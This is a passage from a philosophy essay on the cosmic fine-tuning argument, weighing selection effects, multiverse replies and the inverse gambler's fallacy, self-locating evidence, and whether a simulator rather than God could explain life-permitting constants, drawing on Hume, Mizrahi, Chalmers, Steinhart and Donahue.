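Kotzen gives an example that does not depend on surviving anything. In it, doctors put the egg that became you in a dish just after fertilisation, then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. You were not there to observe anything beforehand, but your existence still seems to be evidence that they stored it carefully. Sober could answer that the egg existed beforehand, whereas our universe had no such earlier stage. But it is hard to see why that matters, since the egg was not an observer. Kotzen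 allows that Sober's defenders can reject the intuition about the egg. They would then have to accept that a person's own existence can never be evidence for or against anything, which seems hard to accept.

If Sober is right anyway, fine-tuning supports neither God nor simulators, because nothing in his calculation depends on who the designer is. It may even count slightly against some designers. Someone who takes our existence for granted should be certain of finding life-permitting constants in a natural universe, or in a simulation that computes a whole universe from its early conditions. They should be less than certain in a local simulation, because its inhabitants could find constants in their physics books that would make life impossible. The same applies to a universe made by an all-powerful God who could keep people alive under any physics.

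### Many universes and no designer

Selection effects can also help explain coincidences. In 1938 the physicist Paul Dirac noted that the electric force between an electron and a proton is about 10⁴⁰ times as strong as the gravity between them, and that the age of the universe in natural atomic units is also roughly 10⁴⁰. He suggested that gravity weakens over time in a way that keeps the two numbers matched. In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke showed that this explanation was unnecessary. We depend on stars like the Sun and on elements that exploding stars produce, so we could only have lived in the period when the two numbers roughly agree.

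Dicke's explanation works because the universe has many periods and observers can live in only some of them. A multiverse would likewise contain many universes, only some of which could have observers. If there are enough universes and their constants differ, at least one will probably permit life, and the selection effect then explains why we find ourselves in a universe that does. If there is only one universe, the selection effect doesn't explain why it permits life, just as the prisoner's being alive to wonder doesn't explain why the marksmen missed.

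How strongly the existence of life somewhere favours many universes over one depends on how many there are. Suppose each universe has a probability p of permitting life, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n universes permits life is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this by p gives the factor by which the existence of life somewhere favours n universes over one. If p is one in a million, the factor is about 10 for ten universes and about 632,000 for a million. It can never exceed 1/p, which here is a million. If p is Barnes's 10⁻¹³⁶, a trillion universes would almost certainly all be lifeless, and it would take roughly 10¹³⁶ universes to make life likely.

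One candidate for such a collection is eternal inflation. In this theory, the universe's early burst of expansion ends in some regions, which become separate "bubble universes", while the space between them keeps expanding forever. Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, points out that this is not enough, because all the bubbles might have the same constants. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, might supply the variation. It has extra dimensions of space that can curl up in about 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each with its own particles and forces. Some physicists speculate that inflation randomly determines how these dimensions curl up in each bubble. There is no direct evidence for this, and string theory is itself speculative.

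### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Kotzen warns that the argument for a designer could succeed even if the argument for a multiverse fails, and vice versa. Some philosophers accept the designer argument but think the multiverse argument rests on a simple mistake about chance.

A gambler walks into a casino, sees somebody roll a double six, and concludes that the player must have been rolling for a long time. This is a mistake, because the roll he saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many rolls came before it. A hundred rolls would raise the chance of at least one double six to about 94 per cent, but they would not change the chance on that particular roll. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the double six is no evidence about how many rolls came before it. The philosopher Ian Hacking named this the inverse gambler's fallacy in 1987 and accused people of committing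 it when they infer from fine-tuning that our universe is the latest in a long series.

Roger White extended the charge in 2000 to every kind of multiverse. More universes make it more probable that some universe permits life, but they don't make it more probable that this one does if its constants were settled independently of the others. White insists that we use the more specific fact, that this universe permits life. Suppose he feels sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drunkenness would make it more probable that somebody in the room feels sick. But White knows that he himself feels sick, and Adam's drinking doesn't make that more probable, so White's sickness gives him no reason to think Adam got drunk.

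P. J. McGrath objected that the casino story leaves out the selection effect, so he changed it. In his version, the gambler waits outside, and the staff call them in only when someone rolls a double six. Being called in is then evidence of many rolls, because more rolls make a call more likely. McGrath argued that we are in a similar position, since we could not have found ourselves in a lifeless universe.

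White replied that McGrath's gambler would come in whoever rolled the double six, but that we would not exist in just any universe that permitted life. If another universe had been habitable and ours had not, other beings would have lived there. In White's own version, there may be many sleepers, each with a partner who rolls two dice once. Each sleeper wakes only if their own partner gets a double six. A sleeper who wakes therefore learns that their partner rolled a double six, but nothing about whether there are other sleepers.

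These sleepers exist before anyone rolls, but we did not exist before our universe had its constants, so Goff offers a different case. Jane learns that her mother's IVF doctor rolled two dice and fertilised the egg only because they came up double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had done the same with other eggs. If the same doctor might have rolled many times for her egg, Jane could reasonably infer many rolls. But that would correspond to our universe's constants being set many times, whereas in a multiverse each universe's constants are set only once.

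One reply is that our universe could not have had other constants, because a universe is defined by its constants and different values would have produced a different universe. On this view, the more universes there are, the more probable it is that ours exists. Goff answers that this does not fit eternal inflation, in which a bubble universe begins as a region of space and random processes then fix its constants. The same region might therefore have turned out lifeless. He compares the region to an embryo that becomes an adult. His answer is convincing for eternal inflation, but it does not cover every kind of multiverse.

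In another reply, Peter Epstein questioned in 2017 how we identify "this" universe. White had said that we were not disembodied spirits waiting for a habitable universe to turn up. Epstein answered that we were also not spirits watching this particular universe and hoping it would be habitable. The gambler can point to a roll before the dice land, but nobody singled out our universe before it had life.

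### Evidence about one's own place

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) turn this worry into a precise objection in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. Suppose there are either one or two universes, labelled "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside, where nobody inside can read the labels. Universe One has the same chance of containing life whether or not Universe Two exists. But a person inside a universe knows only "my universe contains life", not which universe it is. White's calculation applies to Universe One, so it does not show that "my universe contains life" has the same probability, or that this probability is unaffected by the number of universes.

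People disagree about what to infer from such "self-locating" evidence. Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules, which a coin toss can illustrate. You are one of three people. If the coin lands heads, one person sees a red light and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. You see red.

Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, you use only the fact that somebody sees red. That is certain whether the coin lands heads or tails, so you learn nothing about the coin. Under Self-Sampling, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of seeing red was 1 in 3 with heads and 2 in 3 with tails, so tails is now twice as probable as heads. Under Self-Indication, you weight each possibility by the number of people in your position, which also favours tails by two to one. The last two rules give different answers when the total number of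 people varies, because only Self-Indication favours larger populations as such.

Now suppose there are either one or two universes, and each independently has some chance of producing a single observer. The table shows the factor by which your existence favours two universes over one.

| Approach | If each universe has a 1 in 10 chance of life | If life is certain in every universe |
|---|---|---|
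| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1.9 | 1 |
| Self-Sampling | 1.9 | 1 |
| Self-Indication | 2 | 2 |
| White's view | 1 | 1 |

All three rules favour two universes when life is improbable. Isaacs and colleagues also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, any rule that meets certain reasonable conditions will do the same. But under Self-Indication the factor is the same whether life is improbable or certain, so fine-tuning adds no evidence beyond the fact that we exist.

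Compartmentalized Conditionalization and Self-Indication also have an uncomfortable consequence: they allow everyday facts to support a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues consider a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes with a prior probability of one in a million. If the only evidence is that somebody, somewhere, reads a certain long book, almost any book will make this multiverse practically certain, because that exact sequence of words is far more likely to occur somewhere if there are more universes. Self-Sampling avoids this consequence and still makes fine-tuning count as evidence, so it suits the usual multiverse argument best. However, Isaacs and colleagues warn that every precise rule they know of faces serious objections. The three rules as they state them also assume finitely many observers, while most models of eternal inflation produce infinitely many universes.

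The dispute continues. Bradley, in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, thinks that selection effects, not self-location, cause the trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists papers by Saad (2024) and Ruyant (2025) among the defences of the multiverse argument. It also reports Simon Friederich's suggestion that the question may have no determinate answer, because it differs too much from the casino cases on which people agree. The fallacy charge is at least less secure than the dice analogy suggests, since the gambler would have been in the casino however the dice landed.

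### A multiverse as a rival to simulators

Suppose someone initially gives a single undesigned universe a probability of 90 per cent, an undesigned multiverse 9 per cent and simulators 1 per cent. Suppose also that life is nearly certain with a multiverse or simulators, but extremely unlikely in a single universe. Once this person counts life as evidence, the probability of a single universe falls to almost zero. The multiverse rises to 90 per cent and simulators to 10 per cent, but the odds between them are still 9 to 1. The same would be true if God replaced the simulators in this example. If this person had been certain of a multiverse from the start, life would have given no support to either God or simulators. White accepts that good independent evidence for the right kind of multiverse would undermine the fine-tuning argument, although he denies that fine-tuning is itself such evidence.

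If White's objection is correct, this universe is just as unlikely to permit life in an undesigned multiverse as it is if it's the only universe and undesigned. The same priors then give a very different result, with almost all of the probability going to simulators who made our universe for its inhabitants. Whether fine-tuning strongly supports a designer can therefore depend on whether White is right.

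The charge also applies to simulators who create a multiverse on computers by running an enormous number of simulations with random constants, rather than choosing constants with life in mind. If White is right, the other runs would not make it any more probable that ours permits life, so fine-tuning would be no evidence for such simulators. If Isaacs and colleagues are right, fine-tuning would support the existence of these simulators for the same reason that it supports a natural multiverse.

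The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has noted that we could live in a simulation even if there is a multiverse. Simulators could live in one of the habitable universes of a natural multiverse and have built ours on a computer there. Our constants would then be no evidence for the simulators, and any case for their existence would need another basis, such as Bostrom's argument about how many simulations there are likely to be.

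## From a designer to God, or to a simulator

Barnes's figure of 10⁻¹³⁶ doesn't depend on who chose the constants, so we can't use it to infer what the designer is like. Design arguments had this gap long before physicists studied fine-tuning.

### Hume's infant deity

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) as a debate between three characters. Cleanthes argues that the world resembles the things people make, so its cause must resemble a human mind. Philo, a sceptic, accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what such a cause would be like.

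The world we observe is finite, he says, so it gives us no reason to think its maker is infinite. We cannot infer that the maker is perfect either, because we have no other worlds to compare ours with. A peasant who had heard only one poem, the *Aeneid*, could not say whether it was faultless or how it ranked among poems. Even a perfect world might have an unimpressive maker. Someone who admires a ship may take the carpenter for a genius, then find that he is a dull workman who copied a design others had improved over the centuries.

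There might also be several makers, since it takes many people to build a ship or a city. Philo argues that the rule against supposing more causes than we need would exclude this possibility only if we already knew of one being with all the necessary powers. Similarly, if we see one pan of a balance rise but the other is hidden, we know that something is weighing the hidden pan down, but not whether it is one heavy object or many light ones. For all Cleanthes knows, the world is "the first rude essay of some infant deity", or the work of a minor god whose superiors laugh at it.

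Cleanthes replies that all these suppositions still include a designer, which he thinks is enough of a foundation for religion. Demea, the most orthodox of the three, asks how anyone could trust or worship a maker they know so little about.

Simulators would fit Philo's list well. An essay on the religion website Patheos points out that dozens of engineers created the game *SimCity* and hundreds more designed the computer it runs on. A simulated universe would probably have many makers too.

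Hume's objection applies most directly to arguments that first establish a designer and then try to describe it. Craig's argument by elimination needs that second step to reach God. Barnes avoids it by starting with theism and comparing its likelihood with that of naturalism. But Philo's alternatives are then rival hypotheses to theism. If an infant deity would be just as likely as God to make a life-permitting universe, the existence of life doesn't favour God over the infant deity.

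### Putting simulators into the argument

We can replace God in Barnes's four steps with simulators who compute a whole universe and choose its constants. Step 1, the rule about evidence, stays the same. Step 2 must concern a natural universe that nobody simulates, since the simulators may be natural too. Step 3 becomes the claim that the probability of life given simulators is not vanishingly small, and whether this is true depends on what the simulators want. The conclusion is that life strongly favours simulators over an unsimulated natural universe.

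The huge numbers disappear when we compare God with simulators. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a life-permitting universe is 0.5 given God, 0.01 given simulators and 10⁻¹³⁶ given an unsimulated natural universe. Life then favours God over the natural universe by a factor of 5 × 10¹³⁵, and simulators over the natural universe by a factor of 10¹³⁴. But it favours God over simulators by a factor of only 50. Someone who started by thinking simulators a hundred times more probable than God would still think them twice as probable.

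### Mizrahi's argument

Mizrahi (2017), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis*, uses simulators to object to the argument for God. He takes his statement of that argument from Manson. K is the fact that many constants and initial conditions need to be finely tuned for life to develop. E is the fact that our universe does have suitable values. D is the hypothesis that a supernatural designer of immense power and knowledge exists. The argument then runs:

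1. P(E given K and not D) is close to 0.
2. P(E given K and D) is well above 0.
3. P(D given K) is much greater than P(E given K and not D).
4. So P(D given E and K) is well above 0.

Line 3 contains a prior for God, so this is a version of the full Bayesian argument.

People who appeal to a multiverse question the inference from fine-tuning to a designer. Mizrahi grants the designer but questions the inference to a supernatural one. If we live in a simulation, our universe permits life because somebody programmed it to. He supposes that the programmers are humans who have reached a "posthuman" stage of technology, far ahead of us but neither divine nor immensely powerful in the way God is supposed to be. We would observe the same things whether they or God designed the universe. He concludes that the fine-tuning argument is a weak argument for God.

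Mizrahi concedes that simulated people would not be "alive" in the ordinary sense, though their universe would still appear fine-tuned for life. Chalmers need not concede this, because he thinks simulated objects are real and most ordinary beliefs, possibly including the belief that there is life on Earth, would be true in a simulation.

### Undercutting the argument or competing with it

Mizrahi calls the simulation hypothesis an "undercutting defeater", a term he takes from the epistemologist John Pollock. Suppose a wall looks red. If the painter tells you that it is white, you have a reason to think it isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, that undercuts your evidence. The wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives you a reason to think so.

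For this to happen, you need some reason to think the lamp is on. The mere possibility of red lamps doesn't stop people from trusting their eyes. Similarly, if we learned that simulators had chosen our constants, those constants would no longer be direct evidence for God. But we have not learned this, and Mizrahi does not claim that we have.

The argument as Mizrahi states it also has no step from a designer to a supernatural designer, because D already refers to a supernatural designer. The possibility of simulators instead casts doubt on line 1, because "not D" includes cases where natural simulators exist, and a life-permitting universe is not improbable in those cases.

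Suppose, for example, that the prior for God is 10 per cent, life is equally probable given God or simulators, and the only other possibility is a single undesigned universe, in which life is almost impossible. The posterior for God then depends on how we divide the other 90 per cent between simulators and the undesigned universe.

| Share of the 90 per cent that goes to simulators | Posterior for God |
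|---|---|
| None | Almost 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18 per cent |

The simulation hypothesis is therefore an ordinary rival explanation, and how far it weakens the case for God depends on its prior. It can be ignored at a prior of one in a trillion, but not at one in ten. Nikk Effingham (2026), in *Simulations all the way up!*, also treats the hypothesis as a rival. He combines fine-tuning with a weak version of the simulation argument and concludes that atheists have a reason to believe we live in a simulation.

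To readers who find a simulation implausible, Mizrahi replies that they should ask whether it is less plausible than a supernatural designer. He compares the two on four criteria that philosophers of science use to choose between explanations.

### Unification, coherence and simplicity

The criterion of unification favors the explanation that accounts for more and leaves less unexplained. Mizrahi says that a supernatural designer leaves unexplained where it came from, why there is only one and why it wanted life. But we can also ask where simulators came from, how many there are and why they wanted life, so these questions don't favor either hypothesis.

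He also cites the philosopher Marcus Arvan's suggestion that a simulation would explain quantum indeterminacy, the apparent randomness of events such as radioactive decay. Many computer programs are deterministic, though, so the bare hypothesis that we live in a simulation doesn't predict randomness. A more specific version might, but it would have a lower prior. Theists can make similar claims for God. *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, an essay written from a Christian point of view, says that God could explain moral duties and conscious experience, and that a simulator could not. Many philosophers would dispute these claims too.

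Mizrahi's argument is stronger on coherence, or consistency with what we already know. We know that people and computers exist, and we know much less about supernatural beings. But if we live in a simulation, everything we know about computers comes from inside it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers says that the physics of a simulated world is only weakly related to the physics of the world that runs it. Fine-tuning is evidence for simulators only if someone can simulate a conscious being, and our own computers don't show that anyone can.

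Mizrahi argues that the simulation hypothesis is simpler than theism because simulators differ from us only in degree, whereas God would be a new kind of being. But his definition of simplicity also counts the number of things an explanation needs, and by that measure theism is simpler. Theism needs one being, which Swinburne considers very simple, while the simulation hypothesis needs a civilisation, a computer and a universe to put them in.

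### A universe on a grid

Mizrahi puts most weight on testability. He knows of no way to test for a supernatural designer apart from fine-tuning itself. He says a simulated universe should consist of something like pixels, which would cap the energy of particles. He adds that there may be such a cap for cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach Earth from space.

He takes this prediction from *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, by the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012). Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force on a grid, or lattice, of points that replaces continuous space and time. These simulations cover only a few femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton), and the points are a fraction of a femtometre apart. Doubling the width of the simulated region takes about 32 times as much computing, and halving the distance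 between points about 64 times as much. Even so, Beane and colleagues expect that if computers keep improving, scientists will simulate larger and larger regions, perhaps including whole cells and people.

They asked what the inhabitants of such a simulation could detect if the simulators used a cubic grid and the method that needs the least computation. Nobody yet knows how to simulate gravity or the weak nuclear force on a grid, so they assumed the simulators had solved this problem.

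A grid limits how much energy a particle can have. In quantum theory, particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths, and a grid cannot represent waves much shorter than the distance between its points, so a finer grid allows higher energies. Cosmic rays reach energies of around 10¹¹ GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV), so the points can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart. Beane and colleagues also derived limits from precise measurements of magnetism and of the strength of the electromagnetic force, but these would allow a grid hundreds or thousands of times coarser.

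The proposed signature depends on direction. In a cubic grid, neighbouring points are closer along the axes than along the diagonals, so a particle's energy would depend on which way it was moving. This effect is tiny for ordinary particles but becomes large near the maximum energy. If the grid limits cosmic-ray energies, the most energetic rays should arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

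The limit Mizrahi mentions is a different effect from this signature. Kenneth Greisen, and independently Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin, predicted it from ordinary physics in 1966. Radiation from the early universe fills space, and very energetic protons lose energy when they collide with it, so few of them can travel far. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the threshold at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, or 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, though Beane and colleagues give a figure about ten times higher. Observers have found that cosmic rays do become rarer at very high energies, but we should expect this with or without a grid, so it is not evidence that we live in a simulation. The collisions also make a fine grid harder to detect, because they slow protons down before the grid has a noticeable effect on them.

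Finding the cubic pattern would be much better evidence, though not conclusive. Beane and colleagues note that physics could also depend on direction because of a background field that points one way throughout space. Space might even be a grid in a universe that nobody is simulating. Chalmers said in the 2022 podcast that he didn't think anyone had found evidence of such computational shortcuts.

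Failing to find the pattern rules out only the coarser grids. Beane and colleagues expect only the earliest simulations to use such a crude method. Better methods would hide most of the effects, and a perfect simulation would show none. The test could therefore support one kind of simulation, but it could not refute the simulation hypothesis in general. It also wouldn't show whether anybody chose the constants. In a footnote, Beane and colleagues suggest that the cosmological constant could be a rounding error that arose because someone entered zero with too little precision. In that case, we would be living in a simulation even though nobody chose the value of its most finely tuned constant.

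### Whether a simulator would be a god

Chalmers devotes chapter 7 of *Reality+* (2022) to whether God might be a hacker in the next universe up. In *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, an interview in Nautilus, he names three traditional attributes of God that a simulator might share. The simulator created our universe, may be all-powerful within it, and may be able to know everything that happens in it. The last two attributes are weaker than they sound, because programmers can look up and change any number in a weather simulation but still have to run it to find out whether it will rain.

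A simulator would lack other attributes of God. Chalmers sees no particular reason to expect one to be good or wise, and says that ours might be a teenager. *If We're Living in a Simulation, the Gods Might Be Crazy* (2024), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), imagines a sadistic adolescent who started the program ten minutes ago with our false memories already in it, and who might end it by spilling a soda on the computer. A simulator also would not have created all of reality. Chalmers compares simulators to a demiurge, a lesser god who made our world but is not in charge of everything.

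*An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God* quotes a passage from *Reality+* in which Chalmers, an atheist, explains how the idea of simulation changed his view. He used to think that naturalism ruled out a creator who was close to all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. He now thinks a naturalist can accept such a creator, because a natural being in another universe could have these qualities in relation to ours. He remains an atheist because he thinks that a god in the full sense must be worthy of worship, and that no possible being is, including the God of the Bible. Elsewhere in the book he calls the creator of a simulation "our God", so he also uses the word in a weaker sense.

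The essay objects that Chalmers gives no argument for his claim about worship. He says he would respect, admire and even be in awe of a perfect God. The essay argues that if people deserve these attitudes in proportion to their power, knowledge and goodness, a perfect being would deserve them without limit. Chalmers could reply that worship is more than very great admiration, but he would then have to explain the difference.

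A simulator is not God by the definition of theism used here, even if it deserves worship, because it is neither perfectly good nor all-powerful outside its own simulation. Cleanthes, unlike Demea, could still consider the design argument successful if the designer turned out to be a teenage programmer. Goodness also matters to the fine-tuning argument, because theists appeal to God's goodness to explain why God would want life to exist, and simulators would need some other motive.

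### Steinhart's endless series

Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, agrees that the designer of a simulated universe would be another civilisation, but thinks we may reach God by following a series of simulators far enough. He starts from Bostrom's remark that one simulated computer can simulate another. He argues that if we have reason to think our universe runs on a computer in a deeper universe, the inhabitants of that universe have the same reason to think theirs does too. Stopping the series after any particular number of levels would seem arbitrary, so he supposes that it never stops. Each civilisation is more powerful and intelligent than the one it simulates.

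He then adapts an argument by the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz. Suppose there have always been copies of a certain geometry book, each made from an earlier one. The earlier copy explains the later one, but no copy explains why there have been any such books at all. Leibniz concluded that the explanation must lie outside the series.

Steinhart replaces the books with computers. He argues that the best explanation of an endless series of finite computers is an infinite computer on which they all ultimately run. Every finite computer is software in a deeper universe as well as hardware for the universe it simulates, but the infinite computer is only hardware. He calls this infinite computer God and holds that it is infinitely powerful and intelligent and that nobody designed it.

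This God creates our world only through a long chain of lesser creators. Steinhart thinks this picture is less like Christianity than like Neoplatonism, an ancient philosophy in which all reality flows from a single source through lower and lower levels.

Steinhart also has his own version of the fine-tuning argument, in which our universe is tuned for complexity and not specifically for life. He reasons that we have little evidence that life is common, and that slightly different constants would probably make every kind of complexity rare. He infers that our designers value complexity, perhaps for scientific reasons or for entertainment. Life might then interest them only as one complex thing among many.

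The argument for an endless series is weak. A number can look arbitrary and still be correct, as with the eight planets of the solar system. An endless series also doesn't have to lead to anything infinite, since the whole numbers never end, yet each is finite. Steinhart therefore needs Leibniz's principle that everything has a sufficient reason. But anyone who accepts that principle could apply it directly to our own universe and leave out the computers. His argument also gives no reason to think the infinite computer is good. Steinhart himself remains suspicious of arguments that depend on infinite regresses.

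### God and simulators together

In *Simulation Hypothesis and Theism*, Yılmaz (2023) describes two ways a theist could accept that we live in a simulation. God could have made the base universe and left others to create ours, which fits theists' existing belief that God brings many things about indirectly. Alternatively, there could be no base universe, with God running the first simulation as an "unsimulated simulator". Yılmaz notes that the second option would be implausible if simulations have to resemble their simulators.

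By contrast, *Are you praying to a videogame God?* (2023) argues that the simulation hypothesis is a problem for the traditional idea of a personal, all-powerful creator. But simulators might help theists explain suffering. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, discusses the philosopher Barry Dainton's proposal about harm from natural causes, such as earthquakes and disease. If simulators are responsible for this harm, theists can treat it like the harm people do to one another, which many of them explain by free will.

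God and simulators could both exist, so there are four possibilities: God alone, God and simulators, simulators alone, and neither. The earlier table allows for this, since the 10 per cent for God includes the possibility that there are also simulators, and the simulators in the other 90 per cent exist without God.

If God and the simulators both exist and the simulators chose our constants, Mizrahi is right about undercutting. Whether our universe permits life then depends on what the simulators wanted and could do. Given those facts, it makes no difference whether God made the simulators' universe. Someone who knew all this could not treat our constants as direct evidence for God and would have to look elsewhere, for example at whatever made it possible for the simulators to exist.

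## Would God or a simulator make a universe like ours?

Richard Swinburne thinks we can predict, at least roughly, what God would create. A perfectly good being has reason to create good things, and some of the best are creatures who can choose between good and evil and affect each other's lives. He argues that such creatures need bodies to act on each other, so God has reason to make a universe whose physics allows bodies. Collins argues similarly that embodied conscious beings add to the world's moral and aesthetic value.

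### Reading God's mind

Other philosophers doubt that anyone can make such predictions. Jan Narveson says that a super-creator could have made any universe. Sober argues that the less a supposed designer resembles a human being, the less we know about how to recognise its work. For all we know, a mind beyond the universe would like a universe with a single iron atom, or an empty one.

Manson argues that if we have no reason to think God prefers one kind of universe, the probability of a life-permitting one is the number of ways to make such a universe divided by the number of ways to make any universe. An all-powerful God could also create minds without bodies, or keep people alive by miracle where the physics would kill them, so the total number of ways to make a universe is huge and unknown.

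Even if chance is very unlikely to produce a universe like ours, design isn't necessarily more likely to. Miles Donahue, a philosopher at Oxford, explains why in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (2024), using Rota's example of a poker dealer who gives himself three royal flushes in a row. The dealer is almost certainly cheating. Yet any other three particular hands are just as improbable if he deals honestly, and most of them would arouse no suspicion. Royal flushes are suspicious because cheats want them, and someone who had no idea what cheats want would have no reason to suspect the dealer.

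Hawthorne and Isaacs think that uncertainty about what God would want helps the fine-tuning argument. They take the probability of life by chance to be about 1 in 10¹²⁰, and say that anyone with ordinary doubts about God's preferences must assign a higher probability to God wanting a universe like ours. Rota's estimate of one in a billion is far higher. Combined with Barnes's figure for the probability of life by chance, it would favour God over an undesigned universe by a factor of 10¹²⁷.

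Donahue objects that the tiny probability of life arising by chance is not, by itself, evidence for God. His chance of winning a lottery is also tiny, and it is no larger if God exists, because he knows of no reason why God would want him in particular to win. Similarly, someone who thought God equally likely to create any of the possible options would give life about the same tiny probability as if it arose by chance. Hawthorne and Isaacs are right only if there is reason to expect God to favor life over the other options.

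Total scepticism about God's mind would keep us from counting even very striking events as evidence for God. Suppose the stars moved to spell out the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of Christian belief. Almost anyone would count this as evidence for God. Hawthorne and Isaacs say that a sceptic would look foolish replying that nobody can tell how probable this is if God exists, and Barnes has turned such cases into a test that any objection to the fine-tuning argument should pass. Manson replies that a person can doubt one prediction about God without doubting them all. Donahue agrees, but thinks that Manson's reasons for doubt (the strangeness of God's mind and the number of God's options) also apply to the stars.

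Even so, the star example shows only that those reasons are bad. Life could still be extremely improbable given God. Simulators who had heard of Christianity could also rearrange the stars to spell out the creed, so the creed would be evidence of a designer but wouldn't show whether the designer was God or a simulator.

### The value of life

Barnes counts reasons to try to show that life stands out. If a designer could have n equally plausible reasons for making a universe, and wanting life is one of them, the probability of life is at least 1/n. Life would be as probable by chance only if n were about 10¹³⁶. Donahue thinks n is infinite, since a designer might want black holes, exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range. Goff makes a similar point about the strength of the strong nuclear force, which is about 0.007. If it were 0.009, the universe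 might contain exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, and we could then call the universe fine-tuned for that number of neutrons.

Goff and Rota answer that life has objective value, while a particular number of neutrons does not. Rota argues that if we can see a powerful reason for someone to do something and no comparable reason against it, we should give a reasonable probability to their doing it. Donahue accepts this argument for any cosmic designer, including one who is not God.

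People who deny that anything is objectively valuable may be unimpressed, but Donahue points out that they need only admit they could be wrong. If they put the probability of objective value at one in a billion, and the probability that a designer would then make life also at one in a billion, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is still 10¹¹⁸ times Barnes's figure for chance.

The argument works better for God than for an unspecified designer. God is by definition perfectly good, and so cares about what is valuable. Another designer might see that life is valuable and still prefer a universe of three iron atoms. Donahue answers with a thought experiment based on work by the physicists Hsu and Zee, who asked how a creator might send us a message. If we found the first thousand digits of π in the radiation left over from the early universe, we would conclude that some intelligence had put them there,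 without worrying that it might not care about mathematics. But we would be persuaded mainly because someone who wants to be noticed has a reason to use a pattern others will recognise. Life is not obviously a message, so the comparison does little to show that an unknown designer would want life.

Manson argues that even a perfectly good God might have no reason to create anything. If God's value is infinite, adding creatures cannot increase the total, because infinity plus any finite amount is still infinity. Donahue replies that a whole can include more than its part even when both are infinite, just as the whole numbers include the odd numbers as well as the even ones. He also suggests that God might create people for their own sake, without trying to improve the total. This second reply is more natural, since people often do good things for each other without considering the total value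 of the universe.

### Whether God needs the right constants

Even a God who wants people to exist wouldn't need to fine-tune the universe. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu points out that God could have chosen different laws linking mind and matter, under which two electrons could have full mental lives and fall in love, even in a universe without stars or chemistry.

Donahue compares this objection to a bad defence in a murder trial. The police find the defendant's fingerprint on a gun, and his lawyer objects that nobody can say how probable a print in that exact spot would be if he were guilty. The court should ignore this, because a print in that exact spot is no more probable if he is innocent. Similarly, neither theism nor naturalism predicts our particular laws linking mind and matter. Donahue therefore takes those laws as given and asks which constants to expect. If minds need brains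 and God wants minds, God will choose constants that allow brains.

This addresses the electrons, but an all-powerful God could still keep brains working by miracle in a universe of thin hydrogen gas. To expect life-permitting constants, we must also suppose that God prefers creatures to arise and survive through regular laws, perhaps so that they can learn how their world works. Even if the probability of this preference were only one in a million, that would make little difference against 10⁻¹³⁶, but it could decide a comparison between God and simulators.

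*Fine-Tuning Does Not Imply a Fine Tuner* (2017), a Nautilus essay by a writer who believes in God, argues that fine-tuning would, if anything, count against God. Suppose aliens capture you and make you play Russian roulette, and you survive. If you then find that five of the six chambers were loaded, you should conclude that the aliens were hostile and you were lucky, not that they wanted you to live. Friendly aliens would have loaded fewer chambers, and a benevolent God would similarly have made laws under which almost any universe had life.

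The comparison assumes that God left the constants to chance. Captors who made sure the empty chamber came up would not have put you at risk, however many of the other chambers they had loaded. It would still be odd for God to choose laws that need such careful settings if there were laws that didn't, but physicists have not found any. The writer does not think the argument disproves God either, because he doubts we understand God well enough to predict what God would create.

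### Sceptical theism

Many theists express the same doubt when they discuss suffering. The problem of evil is the argument that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would not allow the suffering we see. In an example from the philosopher William Rowe, a fawn trapped by a burning tree dies in agony far from any human being, and no good seems to come of it. Sceptical theists reply that we cannot judge whether God has a reason to allow such things. Michael Bergmann argues that the goods and evils we know about may not be typical of all those there are. Stephen Wykstra compares us to a one-month-old baby trying to understand its parents' motives.

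In *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly* (2024), Donahue argues that if theists can't say God would probably prevent the fawn's death because it is bad, they can't easily say God would probably create people because they are good. There may be goods we have never thought of that are better than conscious life, and God might prefer to create those.

Donahue makes an exception for the version by Kirk Durston, who argues that every event sets off chains of consequences that multiply over time, so nobody can say how history would have gone without it. Someone can accept this about the fawn and still think conscious life good enough for God to want. But Donahue admits that the exception works only if, when we work out how probable God is, we can leave out evidence whose likelihood we cannot judge.

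In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, Johnson (2012) objects to sceptical theism on moral grounds. If the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami may have served some greater good that we cannot detect, then we don't know that it was bad, and the same goes for the Holocaust.

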